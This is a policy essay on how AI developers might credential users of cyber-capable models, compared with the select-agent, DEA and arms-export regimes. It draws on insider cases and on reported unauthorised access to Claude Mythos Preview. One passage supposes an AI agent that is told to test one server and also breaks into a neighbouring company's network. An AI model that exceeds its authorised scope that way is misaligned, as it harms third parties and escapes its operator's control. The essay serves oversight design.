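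Contract disputes also leave less of a public record. Both companies' agreements send most disputes to private arbitration rather than court. The DEA publishes decisions that name the practitioner and describe the misconduct, so other doctors can learn where the limits are. If OpenAI and a bank privately settled a dispute over a misused seat, other banks could easily repeat the mistake.

The developer is also judging its own customer. It may hesitate to suspend a bank that pays it millions a year, or be too quick to suspend a small firm that costs more to investigate than it brings in. A government agency has its own biases, but it doesn't usually lose revenue when it punishes someone. An appeal to an outside body would help with both problems, but neither company's general terms provide for one before a suspension takes effect.

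A contract lets the developer act quickly and on weaker evidence than a criminal court would accept. Anthropic can suspend a customer if it reasonably believes a user is breaking its rules. Because a cyber-capable model can be used to attack many systems in an afternoon, a quick suspension may prevent more harm than a conviction two years later.

### Which law already reaches the user?

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to the analyst whatever her employer agreed with the developer. She commits a crime if she breaks into somebody else's computer without authorisation, or tries to, whether she wrote the exploit herself or got it from an AI model. Prosecutors can therefore charge an approved user who deliberately attacks a competitor without needing a new licensing scheme.

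Prosecutors generally have to prove that an analyst meant to enter a computer without permission, so one who honestly misread a client's letter and tested the wrong company's server would be hard to convict. The bank could still have broken its contract with OpenAI, because the August terms forbade customers to target live systems without authorisation, and did not require proof that anybody meant harm.

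AI agents make this gap more important. An analyst might tell an agent to test one server and later find that it has also broken into a neighbouring company's network. She didn't intend the second intrusion, and the agent can't be prosecuted. Under its November service terms, OpenAI holds users responsible for the actions its agentic features take on their behalf and requires them to set appropriate limits and provide oversight that suits the task.

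That rule at least ensures somebody is responsible, and it encourages the analyst to set the agent's limits before she leaves it running. It seems harsh if she set clear limits and the model didn't follow them, since the developer trained the model and can better fix it. A fairer rule would base responsibility on whether the analyst gave the agent too much freedom or the developer supplied an agent that didn't follow reasonable instructions. Investigators could often use the logs to determine which happened.

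Criminal law does little before an attempt begins. If a bank analyst asks a model for exploits she doesn't need for her work, she may not yet have committed a crime. The developer can still suspend her access, and the bank can ask her what she was doing.

### Would a named official become a scapegoat?

A developer could require each approved organisation to name one person who answers for its user accounts, but the organisation might choose someone it can blame and doesn't have to listen to. For example, the person named by a bank might ask for money to monitor how analysts use the model, and the finance director might refuse. If an analyst used the model to attack a competitor six months later, the bank could fire that person, tell the developer it had dealt with the problem, and still not pay for monitoring.

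Heavy personal penalties could make this worse. Experienced people might turn the job down and leave it to someone junior who doesn't understand the risk. An official who feared prosecution might refuse every difficult test, including the ones that would find serious flaws. She might also avoid writing down her concerns in case an investigator later read them.

The argument for naming one responsible official is that people easily neglect a duty they share. The security team may assume that IT reads the logs, while IT assumes that the developer does. When an alert arrives, each can reasonably believe that someone else is handling it. A named official knows that the alert is her job, and the developer knows whom to call.

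There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. The select agent program's summary of compliance actions for 2024 counts laboratories and matters sent to the FBI but doesn't count responsible officials separately, so it doesn't show how often officials take the blame for other people's violations or how often fear of blame makes them act sooner.

The objection seems strongest where the official is responsible for misuse she has no power to prevent, and where punishing her lets the institution escape blame. A developer could avoid both problems by keeping the bank fully answerable whoever signed the form, as OpenAI did in August, and by holding the official to account only for what she knew and could have done. She would be at fault for ignoring a clear report of misuse, but not for failing to spot a well-hidden attack by a trusted colleague.

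The developer would also have to give the bank a good enough reason to risk reporting misuse. OpenAI's August addendum required the bank to report suspected misuse but promised nothing in return, so a bank that reported promptly could have lost access and faced a large bill. The arms-export regime handles this better, since companies that report their own violations can hope for more lenient treatment. A developer could promise that it will normally suspend only the seats involved while it investigates, if the official reports misuse promptly and the bank cooperates.

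## How does each design deal with insiders?

An insider is someone who misuses access they obtained lawfully, so every insider has already passed the scheme's admission check. Repeating the check rarely helps, because a person who has started stealing usually has the same name and clean record as before. Someone has to notice a change in the person's behavior, which a manager or colleague might do in an institution. A user with an individual credential may work alone, in which case the best way to detect misuse is to review a record of their activity.

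### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to three media offices and two US senators. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports 22 cases of anthrax, including five deaths. After seven years the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government microbiologist. He killed himself in July 2008 as the FBI was preparing charges, so no jury heard the evidence. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010 and said Ivins had acted alone.

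The case against Ivins rested partly on a flask of anthrax spores. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the government's summary, which says investigators traced the anthrax to a batch of spores that Ivins had created and maintained. If they were right, he didn't need to break in anywhere, because looking after the spores was part of his job.

The FBI asked the National Research Council to review the science. The council's committee agreed that the letters contained mainly the Ames strain of anthrax, but found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from, according to National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). In KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011), the committee's vice chair, David Relman, said the evidence supported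 a link to the flask but did not "definitively demonstrate" one. This doesn't clear Ivins, since the FBI had other evidence, such as a chart of the hours he spent in the laboratory at night, which is in the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents*.

The FBI took seven years to conclude that Bruce Ivins had sent the 2001 anthrax letters, and part of its evidence is still open to doubt. Better records of who handled the spores might have settled the question sooner. A stricter check when Ivins was hired would have helped only if it had predicted his later conduct.

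### Suitability rules for the most dangerous agents

The FBI's records check isn't enough for Tier 1 agents, which include the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. According to the Federal Register, the government put them in Tier 1 because they pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and could cause mass casualties or devastate the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence.

Section 73.11 of eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* gives a laboratory some choice in what it considers when assessing a person's suitability for access. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* lists optional sources such as credit checks, driving records, health evaluations and drug tests. An employer could therefore learn that a technician is deep in debt, which wouldn't make her a "restricted person" under the FBI check.

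For ongoing monitoring, the Federal Select Agent Program suggests several methods, including yearly reviews of a scientist's technical, safety and security performance, periodic checks of her criminal record, and reviews of whether her duties still require access. The access review is easy to forget, because a scientist who has moved to a safer project may keep her old permissions for years without doing anything wrong.

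If the laboratory learns that someone with access has been indicted for a serious crime, the responsible official (RO) must remove that person's access immediately. Most warning signs are less clear. The program recommends that, if possible, a committee advise the RO on these cases, with help from departments such as human resources and security. A committee may be slower, but it makes it harder for one manager to protect a friend or get rid of an enemy.

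Section 73.11 also requires procedures for people to report problems with themselves and their colleagues. For example, a technician who starts drinking heavily after a divorce is supposed to tell the laboratory if this could affect her ability to work safely or protect the agents, and so are her colleagues. Self-reporting will hardly ever reveal a planned theft, because a thief has no reason to confess. It's more useful for honest people in trouble, some of whom might otherwise make a dangerous mistake or become easy to blackmail.

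Colleagues have a better chance of noticing a thief, but they may not want to ruin someone's career over a suspicion. The laboratory must train staff in how to report and what happens after a report. It would probably get more reports if the usual first step were a few weeks away from the dangerous agents rather than dismissal. Medical privacy also limits what it can ask. The Federal Select Agent Program says the rules don't specifically require laboratories to monitor people's medication or medical problems, and a laboratory that does so must follow the relevant privacy and employment laws.

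Everyone with access to any select agent, Tier 1 or not, must immediately report lost keys, suspicious behaviour and signs that someone has altered the inventory. They may not share passwords or keycards. After a theft or loss, the laboratory must audit everything under the control of the lead scientist concerned.

Many of the physical rules target outsiders. A Tier 1 laboratory needs at least three security barriers, but approved staff can pass the last one. The rule on working hours is more useful against insiders, because only people whom the RO or her delegate has specifically approved may enter outside normal hours. An approved scientist can still work alone, because Section 73.11 doesn't require a second person in the room.

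For smallpox, the rules are much stricter. Anyone with unescorted access needs a Top Secret clearance, staff must watch the storage area by closed-circuit television, and security must be told before anyone enters the laboratory after hours and again when they leave. Few organisations could apply such rules to every dangerous material. A developer could keep its most intrusive monitoring for the few users whose access would let them attack power grids, and ask much less of people who analyse malicious software.

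People who run the checks also need to be checked. The Federal Select Agent Program requires Alternate Responsible Officials with access to Tier 1 agents to go through the same suitability process as other staff. Similarly, the administrator who assigns seats at the bank with forty analysts should go through the same checks as the analysts.

### Counting tablets and prescriptions

Theft is easier to detect in a hospital than in a pathogen laboratory because tablets, unlike pathogens, don't multiply. If a nurse takes ten oxycodone tablets from a locked cabinet and the patients' charts account for only eight, somebody can ask her about the other two. This check works best when the cabinet records who opened it and how much they took, and when someone other than the nurse compares the cabinet's record with the charts.

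A hospital can also compare nurses who do similar work. A nurse who takes out three times as much oxycodone as the others on her ward may be stealing, or she may have the patients just out of surgery. The difference gives her manager a reason to check which patients she was treating. Colleagues may also notice that a patient is still in severe pain after a dose the chart says he received.

The hospital has to report thefts to the DEA, even though a report may lead to questions about its own controls. Its managers may be tempted to stay silent, but regular counts of the pharmacy's stock make it hard to hide the loss of several thousand tablets.

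A doctor with her own practice may have nobody nearby to count her tablets. She can also cause harm without handling any drugs, by selling prescriptions that strangers fill elsewhere. State prescription monitoring programmes help by collecting pharmacies' records of the controlled drugs they dispense. A pharmacist who fills three of a doctor's opioid prescriptions a week may see nothing odd, but the state's database might show that forty other pharmacies do the same, for a total of more than 120 a week.

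Prescription monitoring programmes give individual credentialing some of the supervision that an employer would otherwise provide. Their records don't show whether each prescription was right, and a cancer specialist's prescribing will look unusual beside a family doctor's. But they can show investigators where to start, which is valuable to an agency that rarely visits the people it registers.

A state can see all of a doctor's prescriptions by collecting records from many pharmacies. An AI developer already receives every request to its hosted model, but it sees only the use of its own models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's public terms describe no shared database of suspicious use, so neither company can see a user's whole record across developers.

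### The manager who sold exploits

Peter Williams's case is probably the best guide to what an insider might do with a cyber-capable AI model, although he stole existing exploits rather than using a model to write new ones. He was the general manager of L3Harris Trenchant, the part of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds flaws and develops exploits. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The company had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies.

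An identity check wouldn't have helped, since Williams was who he said he was. A look at his career might even have made him seem more trustworthy, because Lawfare reports that he had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 to the mid-2010s. He misused access that the company had given him, so he didn't have to break into its secure network.

Williams admitted that his thefts cost his employer $35 million. The risk of such a large loss gave the company a strong reason to catch him, but that wasn't enough. A developer that makes its customers pay for misuse gives them a reason to look for insiders who misuse their access, but the customers also need a way to find them.

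The FBI alerted L3Harris to leaked source code in 2024, and the internal investigation that followed involved Williams himself, according to court filings described in Today's General Counsel's *L3Harris Trade Secrets Case Advances After Former Executive Pleads Guilty*. An employee who suspected him would have needed somebody else to tell. Anonymous federal hotlines give staff at select agent laboratories that option, and an AI developer could similarly let a bank's analysts report their own managers directly to it.

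An empowered official probably couldn't have stopped him, since he had no reason to ask for an export licence. The best chance of stopping him may have been a record of which components he copied, if someone outside his control had read it and asked why a general manager needed them.

A hosted model has an advantage here because the developer can keep a record that the customer's managers can't edit. But the record covers only use of the model. If an analyst uses the model to write an exploit for a test her bank has approved, then sells a copy six months later, the developer sees only the request for the approved test. Once the exploit is written, the bank has to protect it as it would one written by a person.

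### The responders who joined the attackers

Angelo Martino and Kevin Martin worked for DigitalMint, where they negotiated with criminals on behalf of companies hit by ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at another firm, Sygnia. The Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced* says that in 2023 the three men attacked American companies with ransomware called BlackCat. One victim paid about $1.2 million. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty in December 2025, and each received a four-year sentence.

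Martino also sold BlackCat's operators confidential information about how much his own clients were willing to pay. Five of those clients paid a combined $75.3 million, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*.

DigitalMint says its controls included background checks. But CyberScoop, citing court records, reports that Martino was already involved in crime when the firm hired him in 2022, and background checks can't reveal crimes that nobody has discovered. Martino had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at well-known firms, so he would probably have looked like a good candidate for an individual credential too.

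Peer reporting had a weakness in this case because one of Martino's colleagues, Martin, was his accomplice. DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. The firm says the men hid their actions, and that it dismissed Martino as soon as the Justice Department told it about the investigation in April 2025. The conspiracy had begun two years earlier.

At least one clue appeared in a negotiation chat that DigitalMint could read, where the attackers told a hospitality company that they knew about its insurance and how much it could pay. A second negotiator reading the chat might have wondered who had told them. The chat wouldn't have proved anything, since ransomware gangs often steal victims' financial documents, but the second negotiator could have compared it with Martino's other cases.

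A log of AI use would have been less helpful. It would have missed the leak that led to most of the payments, because Martino didn't need a powerful model to tell criminals what was in his clients' insurance policies. If the three men had used a hosted model to prepare their attacks, the developer might have seen requests targeting companies that had never hired them.

### When the employee isn't who he says he is

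North Korean workers have obtained remote jobs at American companies with false or stolen identities. Such a worker is an insider in a slightly different sense from Williams, because he got his access by deception. But once the company has given him an account, its systems treat him like any other employee.

An identity check is most likely to work in a case like this. If the bank hired one of these workers as a security analyst and gave him a seat, a developer that approved only the bank would have no check of its own to catch him. A developer that checked each analyst's photo ID and face itself might catch him, especially if it didn't rely on the same documents as the bank.

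A manager who has met an analyst in person, or a colleague who has shared an office with her, can also confirm who she is. No one can do this at a company whose staff have only met on video calls. Before giving a remote employee an account for attack work, an AI developer could require an in-person ID check, like the one a hospital's credentialing office makes for electronic prescribing. This would be awkward for firms with staff in twenty countries.

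A record of use might also reveal him, but only after he did something unusual. If he did his job properly and sent his salary to North Korea, his requests to the model would look much like everyone else's.

### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Developers also have insiders. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's computer system. At that stage it had found no sign of a breach beyond the vendor's system, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

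Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) relied on an unnamed source and on documents Bloomberg had seen. The source said that a few members of a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them reportedly had access through a job at an Anthropic contractor (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model*, 2026). Anthropic's public statement confirmed the investigation but not these details.

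If the account is right, even careful vetting of Anthropic's customers wouldn't have stopped the group, because it didn't get in as a customer. The select agent program avoids this gap by requiring approval for anyone who can get hold of a select agent, whatever their job. A developer that copied the rule would have to apply it to its own engineers and its vendors' staff, as well as to the bank.

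SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, again from Bloomberg's source, that the group used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity. That's reassuring about the harm, but monitoring for dangerous requests won't detect an unauthorised person who asks harmless questions. To find that person, the developer has to check who is signing in and from which device.

### What the developers require

Anthropic's conditions cover some of these problems. To get Red Team Access, an organisation must attest that it runs background checks, uses accounts on its own company domain, manages its staff's devices and restricts what those devices can send to outside networks. For Specialized Access, it also needs malware protection on those devices and single sign-on.

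The background check is the weakest of these against insiders, as Martino's case shows. Anthropic's published requirements also don't specify what the check must cover, so one bank might search court records in several states while another calls a former employer. The controls on devices and networks are more useful once someone has begun misusing their access. If an analyst can use the model only from a bank-managed computer, the bank has a better chance of seeing what she does with an exploit the model has written.

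Anthropic is also phasing out API keys in the programme because anyone who copies a key can use the model, which makes users hard to identify. In Claude Console, the two higher tiers require customers to turn API keys off. Defense Access allows keys that expire within seven days, but Anthropic will stop allowing them on 15 December.

Anthropic retains data about participants' use and, by default, requires human review of automated safety flags. Most customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, can't join yet because Bedrock doesn't support this review. Anthropic could have admitted them anyway and relied on the automated flags, so it seems to consider human review worth some lost business.

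Some customers have good reason to object to data retention. A record of a bank's security work would include flaws the bank hasn't fixed, and anyone who stole it would know where to attack. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for Anthropic's strongest models can keep it when they use the programme internally. This protects their secrets, but if one of their analysts attacked a competitor, Anthropic would have much less data to examine afterwards.

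A newer system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is designed to avoid this choice. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes it as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Anthropic says eligible organisations will be able to store the data in cloud systems they control once the system is generally available. The bank could then keep its flaws private and still have a record to consult. However, somebody in Williams's position might have authority over the people who keep that record, so the bank should give control of it to a department he doesn't run.

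OpenAI's August terms relied more on the customer to notice and report misuse by its staff. OpenAI acknowledged on the same application page that its extra checks would not prevent every misuse, and said they worked alongside its other cyber safeguards. This seems realistic, because even a customer that supervises its staff carefully may be the last to learn of misuse, as DigitalMint says it was.

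Somebody also has to review the alerts. If each of the bank's forty analysts ran ten sessions a day, and the monitoring system wrongly flagged one session in a thousand, the bank's sessions would produce a false alarm every two or three days. A developer with a thousand customers of that size would get about 400 false alarms a day. The reviewers would often have to ask the bank whether an analyst had permission for a test.

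If the developer questioned a bank employee's use of the model, her manager could probably answer in a few minutes, and the developer could ask a second person at the bank if it doubted the manager. A freelance researcher has no manager or colleague to ask, so the developer would have to ask her for the system owner's letter of permission and then confirm it with the owner, which could delay her work for days.

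## What happens when people change jobs?

A person who leaves her job usually no longer needs access after her last day, but she keeps it until somebody removes it. If she moves to another approved organisation, she may need access again within a week, and she may not want her new employer to know why she left her last job. If she was the official in charge of access, her old employer may have nobody left with the authority to remove anyone's access.

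| Scheme | A user leaves | A user moves to another approved organisation | The official in charge leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select agents | The RO tells the program immediately and gives the reason | The new laboratory adds her, sometimes after a new FBI check | The laboratory tells the program immediately and needs an approved replacement |
| DEA | The hospital updates its list of codes | The new hospital issues its own code, but a doctor's own registration stays with her | The hospital needs no named official to issue codes |
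| ITAR | The company ends her access under its own rules | The new employer decides, within the limits on foreign staff | The company reports the change within five days if she was a director or senior officer |
| Anthropic | An administrator removes her, with no published deadline | An administrator there adds her, but an individual's approval stays with her | The published rules don't say how to replace a team's leader |
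| OpenAI (August terms) | The customer may give access only to its own staff | The new employer needs its own approval | The customer reports changes to its application |

### When a user leaves

Section 73.10 of the rules, as published by eCFR, requires a laboratory's Responsible Official to notify the Federal Select Agent Program immediately when the laboratory ends a scientist's access to select agents, and to give the reason. The removal takes effect as soon as the program receives the notice, even if it hasn't yet approved the paperwork. Adding a scientist is much slower, because she can't have access until she has passed the FBI check. This difference makes sense because losing a few weeks of a scientist's work after a mistaken removal is less serious than losing a pathogen, which could happen if she is left on the list by mistake.

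Sending the notice doesn't end the scientist's access, so the program tells the RO to make sure that she can no longer get in, for example by taking back her keys, changing the locks or disabling her password. Section 73.11 requires the laboratory's security plan to explain how it will change locks and permissions, including those on computers, after staff changes. If a scientist stays at the university but moves to a project that doesn't involve select agents, the laboratory must change her access to its inventory files as well as to its rooms.

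The rules are stricter when the person leaving is a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. The laboratory must count everything in long-term storage that was under her control, and count again when a new principal investigator arrives, according to eCFR. Without these counts, a missing vial might go unnoticed for months, and nobody would know whether to question the old leader or the new one. The Federal Select Agent Program sent the FBI one report in 2024 about a former employee associated with a loss. It gave no details, so we can't tell whether the person took anything.

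A laboratory doesn't have to notify the Federal Select Agent Program when it suspends a scientist's access without ending it. The program also encourages laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to let staff give up access temporarily, for example during a long illness, and doesn't require notice of that either. People are probably more willing to step back from dangerous work if doing so doesn't create a federal record.

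However, a laboratory could use this rule to avoid an awkward report. Suppose it suspends a scientist because she has been behaving strangely, and she resigns before anyone finds out why. The RO must report that her access has ended, but could truthfully give "left the job" as the reason. The laboratory's plan must cover how it reports suspected crimes to the police, but strange behaviour often isn't a crime.

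A hospital has a simpler task when a resident leaves. Her internal prescribing code is valid only for her work there, and the hospital has to keep its list of codes current, so it should remove her name when her job ends. A pharmacist who phones to check a prescription would then learn that she no longer works there, but one who doesn't phone might still fill it. If she has her own DEA registration, leaving the hospital doesn't by itself end it.

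Under the ITAR, an arms exporter usually doesn't have to tell the government when an engineer leaves. Section 122.4, as reproduced by FindLaw, gives a company five days to report a change in its directors, senior officers, partners or owners. The same deadline applies if it changes its name, address, legal structure, ownership or control, or if it sets up, buys or sells certain subsidiaries or affiliates. The list doesn't include an ordinary engineer's departure, and changes outside it can wait for the annual renewal. The company itself has to make sure that a former engineer can no longer open its missile drawings.

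### When a user moves to another approved organisation

A scientist approved for access to select agents gets a unique number from the program and keeps it if she changes laboratories, but she may need a new FBI check. CDC's *FSAP Security Risk Assessments FAQs* says that a person removed by one laboratory can "possibly" join another without a new check. If the first laboratory ended her access, she must complete a new form and give her fingerprints again, because the program removes the paperwork and biometric data from her earlier check.

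A scientist who already has approval at one laboratory can get it at a second without a new check. The second laboratory contacts the first, gets her number and adds her to its own registration. It therefore seems to matter whether this happens before she leaves her old job. If a laboratory in Boston adds her while she still works in Texas, she can probably start at once. If she leaves Texas first and takes a month off, she probably has to start the approval process again, even though she poses no more risk than before.

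She also needs more than the FBI's check. The new laboratory has to decide that her work requires access, and it must assess her suitability itself if she will handle the most dangerous agents. The program relaxes this for people who visit a laboratory for training, usually for less than 30 days. The host can accept checks that the visitor's home laboratory has already made, as long as it records that it did so. It can also turn the visitor away if it can't confirm their status.

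If a scientist's home laboratory ends her access while she is visiting another laboratory, its responsible official (RO) must immediately warn the host laboratory's RO. Section 73.10 does not require a similar warning to a permanent new employer. The old laboratory instead tells the program why it ended her access, so any warning to the new employer has to go through the government.

When a resident changes hospitals, the new hospital has to confirm that she may prescribe and then give her a new code. A doctor with her own DEA registration avoids this step, but if she moves to another state, she needs permission to practise there. An engineer at an arms exporter has no personal approval. If she is a US person, her new employer can show her its drawings on her first day. If she isn't, the new employer will generally need its own licence, because the previous licence covered only her old employer's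 exports.

### Would a personal registration carry a warning?

Suppose a hospital technician steals fentanyl from an operating theatre. A colleague finds a used syringe in the technician's locker, and the technician resigns before the hospital can prove anything. A month later she applies for a similar job in another state.

Suppose a hospital employee steals drugs. The DEA can't take away her registration, because she never had one. Like a nurse, she handled the drugs under the hospital's registration. The hospital must report the theft, but her next employer may still not hear about it. That employer may call the hospital for a reference and learn only the dates she worked there. The hospital may fear that she will sue if it says more, and she no longer puts its own patients at risk.

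A personal registration would at least provide a place to record the warning. When a doctor applies to the DEA for registration, a specialist can check whether she has surrendered an earlier one or been investigated. If technicians had to register too, the second hospital could ask to see the technician's registration before giving her access to the drugs.

But the registration would show the warning only if somebody had reported her. A hospital that wanted to avoid a scandal could accept her resignation, describe the missing fentanyl as a counting error and leave her record clean. Her next employer might then be less careful than if she had no registration, because a valid registration looks like evidence that she is safe.

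The select agent program addresses part of this problem by requiring laboratories to give a reason whenever an approved scientist's access ends. Each scientist also keeps the same identification number when she changes jobs, so the program can tell that the person who left a laboratory in Texas is the one who has applied in Boston. It isn't clear how much of the Texas laboratory's reason an official would see, since the program removes much of her old file.

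Passing warnings between employers also puts honest people at risk. A manager who dislikes a scientist could report that she left because she was unsuitable. She can appeal if the government denies or revokes her approval. But if the laboratory decides that she is unsuitable to work with the most dangerous agents, the rules don't require it to offer an appeal, and the program only suggests that it consider one. Anyone whose record follows them from job to job should be able to see and challenge it.

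### When the official leaves

A laboratory that loses its RO must tell the select agent program immediately. It may continue to keep or use the agents only if it appoints another person who has passed the FBI check and meets the other requirements for the job. If no colleague qualifies, the laboratory can't lawfully keep the agents for long.

The Federal Select Agent Program approves an Alternate Responsible Official (ARO) in advance to take over all the powers and duties of the Responsible Official (RO) when the RO is away. The rules don't require a laboratory to have an ARO, but the program recommends at least one as best practice. A laboratory without one would have difficulty covering even a two-week holiday, since either the RO or an ARO must be present during business hours.

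There can be only one responsible official (RO) at a time, so the staff always know who is in charge. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the RO can ask other people to write plans, train staff or keep records, but only an approved alternate responsible official (ARO) can stand in for the RO. Even a laboratory manager who knows all the procedures can't take over without that approval.

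If the responsible official plans to leave, the laboratory must apply to change its registration and wait for approval before it makes the replacement. An official who gives two weeks' notice might leave before the approval arrives, but the alternate responsible official can fill in until then.

Laboratories need these rules fairly often. In 2024, the program had 230 registered entities and approved 46 changes of RO, or one for every five entities. Fewer than a fifth of laboratories may have been affected, since some may have made more than one change. Even so, a laboratory will probably change its RO at least once in ten years.

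An arms exporter can replace an empowered official much faster. The State Department doesn't have to approve the appointment, so the company could give a qualified employee written signing authority the same afternoon the old official leaves. This avoids a period when nobody can sign, but nobody outside the company checks whether the successor understands the job.

The State Department may not know that the official has changed. The company must report her departure within five days if she was also a senior officer, such as the general counsel, but section 122.4 doesn't require a separate notice if she was a compliance manager below that level. An official who resigned because her employer kept ignoring her advice could therefore leave without the department finding out.

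The ITAR deal better with the sale of a whole company, which can give hundreds of people a new employer at once. If the buyer is foreign, the company must tell the State Department at least 60 days before the sale (Federal Register, 2024). After a merger, the new company must list the licences it wants to keep using, and any it leaves off become invalid. A developer might want similar notice before a foreign company buys one of its approved testing firms, since the new owners could replace the managers and control who gets the seats.

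### How the developers handle the same events

At the bank with forty analysts, an administrator can replace an analyst who leaves without applying to Anthropic again, as long as anyone she adds to the two higher tiers belongs to the team the bank named. The new user must also meet the tier's security requirements. Anthropic's published rules set no deadline for removing someone who leaves. On a Team plan, the administrator would have to remove the departing analyst from the account altogether.

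The bank doesn't have to list every member of its testing team, so a new tester can presumably take over an empty seat the day they join. This is convenient, but what Anthropic knows about the team slowly goes out of date. If a fifth of the testers left each year at random, only about half of the original team would remain after three years. The certificates and conference talks that persuaded Anthropic to approve the team might belong to people who now work elsewhere.

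The same problem arises if the team's leader leaves. Applicants can't edit an application after they submit it, and Anthropic doesn't say whether they must report a new leader. Anthropic can review a customer's access at any time. But a fixed renewal date, like the three-year limit for select agent laboratories, would require the bank to show that its current team is as good as the one Anthropic approved.

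OpenAI's August 2026 terms put more of this duty on the customer. The bank had to tell OpenAI about any material change to the information in its application, and failing to report in writing that the information was out of date counted as a material breach of the contract. The terms didn't specify whether one analyst's departure would be material. Losing one of forty analysts probably wouldn't be, but losing the whole testing team probably would.

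Once an analyst left the bank, it could no longer give her access, but it remained responsible for anything she did with a login that still worked. The bank therefore had a good reason to close her account on her last day, although the terms set no deadline for doing so.

The employee who submitted the application had also personally promised to report changes. If she left, the bank would still have to report them, but there might be nobody there who had personally promised to. OpenAI could fix this by asking her successor to make the same promise.

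An individual's approval doesn't depend on an employer. If a freelance researcher with Defense Access takes a job at a bank and leaves a year later, she can keep her approval throughout. It covers only her, so she can't share it with her new colleagues. Anthropic warns applicants that they can't change an account's email address later, so a researcher who applied with a work address might lose access to the account when she leaves that job.

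A person can be approved both individually and through an employer. If someone with her own Daybreak Blue approval leaves an employer that has Daybreak Red, she would presumably keep Blue but lose the extra help from GPT-6 Astra that came with the job. That seems right, because the employer was supposed to supervise the more dangerous work.

### How much does a week's delay matter?

A hypothetical security firm has 75 seats, the most that Anthropic allows for Red Team Access, and 20% of its users, or 15 people, leave each year. If the administrator takes seven days to remove each person, former staff have a total of 105 person-days of access that they shouldn't have. If she takes one day, the total falls to 15 person-days.

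Even 105 person-days of stale access is only about 0.4% of the 27,375 person-days that the firm's 75 seats provide in a year. But the longest delays matter most, and they don't show up in an average. If the administrator removes fourteen people within a day but forgets the fifteenth for a year, the total is 379 person-days, compared with 105 if she takes a week to remove each person. Comparing the seat list with the payroll each month would catch that mistake.

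The sum also leaves out notice periods. If each of the 15 people works two weeks' notice, together they have 210 person-days of access after deciding to leave. None of this access counts as stale, because they still work for the firm. Most will spend those weeks finishing their projects, but anyone who wants to take an exploit to a new job has plenty of time to copy it.

Shared API keys can also let people keep access after they leave. Suppose a team with Defense Access connects its software to the model through one key and replaces the key every seven days. An administrator might close a leaver's seat within an hour, but a leaver who has copied the key can use it until the team replaces it. If people leave at random points in the week, those who copied the key would keep access for three and a half days on average, or about 52 person-days in total for 15 leavers. Anthropic's ban on API keys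 for Defense Access, due on 15 December, will close this gap.

The calculation also assumes that the risk ends when the firm removes the seat. The firm might dismiss a tester for using the model to probe a company that wasn't a client. If it closed her seat within minutes, she would add nothing to the total. She could then join another approved firm, whose administrator would give her a new seat.

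Anthropic might not connect the tester's two accounts. It doesn't describe an identity check for an organisation's ordinary users, and she would have a different company email address at each firm. If she applied for Defense Access as an individual, Anthropic would check her photo ID but might have no earlier ID to compare it with. If the first firm had reported her by name, Anthropic could look for that name in new applications, but it might still miss her if her new employer added her to its team.

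An identifying number like the one the select agent program uses would help Anthropic recognise her. The first firm could report only the date it removed her and whether it suspected misuse, not her whole employment history. Anthropic could then look into any suspicion before another customer gave her a seat. She could still try OpenAI, which wouldn't have the number unless the two companies shared it.

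## Which design fits which kind of cyber access?

Individual credentialing suits low-risk defensive work, because it admits people who have no employer and gives them few capabilities that could do serious damage. Exploit development and penetration testing also require an organisation, because someone has to confirm that the system's owner agreed to the test. For the most dangerous functions, a developer probably needs to register the organisation, verify each user and hold a named official accountable.

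### What an institution adds

A bank can pair a new analyst with an experienced one, stop exploits from leaving its computers and pay for any damage. A lone researcher usually can't do any of this. If an analyst asks a model to break into a payroll server, the bank can also check that it owns the server and that the payroll department agreed to the test.

Approving one institution can also protect many others. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) suggests that one way to set priorities is to start with companies that run security or cloud services for many customers. Better tools at one of these companies could quickly help thousands of small businesses that would never apply for access themselves.

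But some institutions can barely supervise anyone. Ee and Kraprayoon write that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often run critical systems, underinvest in security and compete for staff with richer employers such as banks. A small water company may have one IT manager and nobody who understands his work well enough to check it. Registering the company would give the developer an organisation to sue, but the company would provide very little supervision of the IT manager's use of the model.

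Institutions are also attractive targets. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, warn that limiting the best models to selected defenders gives attackers a good reason to target them. A thief who takes over an administrator's account at a firm with 75 seats could assign himself a seat, and the firm might not notice. Taking over a freelancer's account gets him only that account, and the freelancer is more likely to notice someone else using it.

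People without an institution lose most from institutional registration. In June 2026, disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for people who find and report software flaws, complained that security researchers weren't among the vetted defenders getting early access to restricted models. Anthropic and OpenAI now admit individuals to their lower tiers, so the complaint is partly out of date, but it still applies to anyone who works alone and needs to develop exploits.

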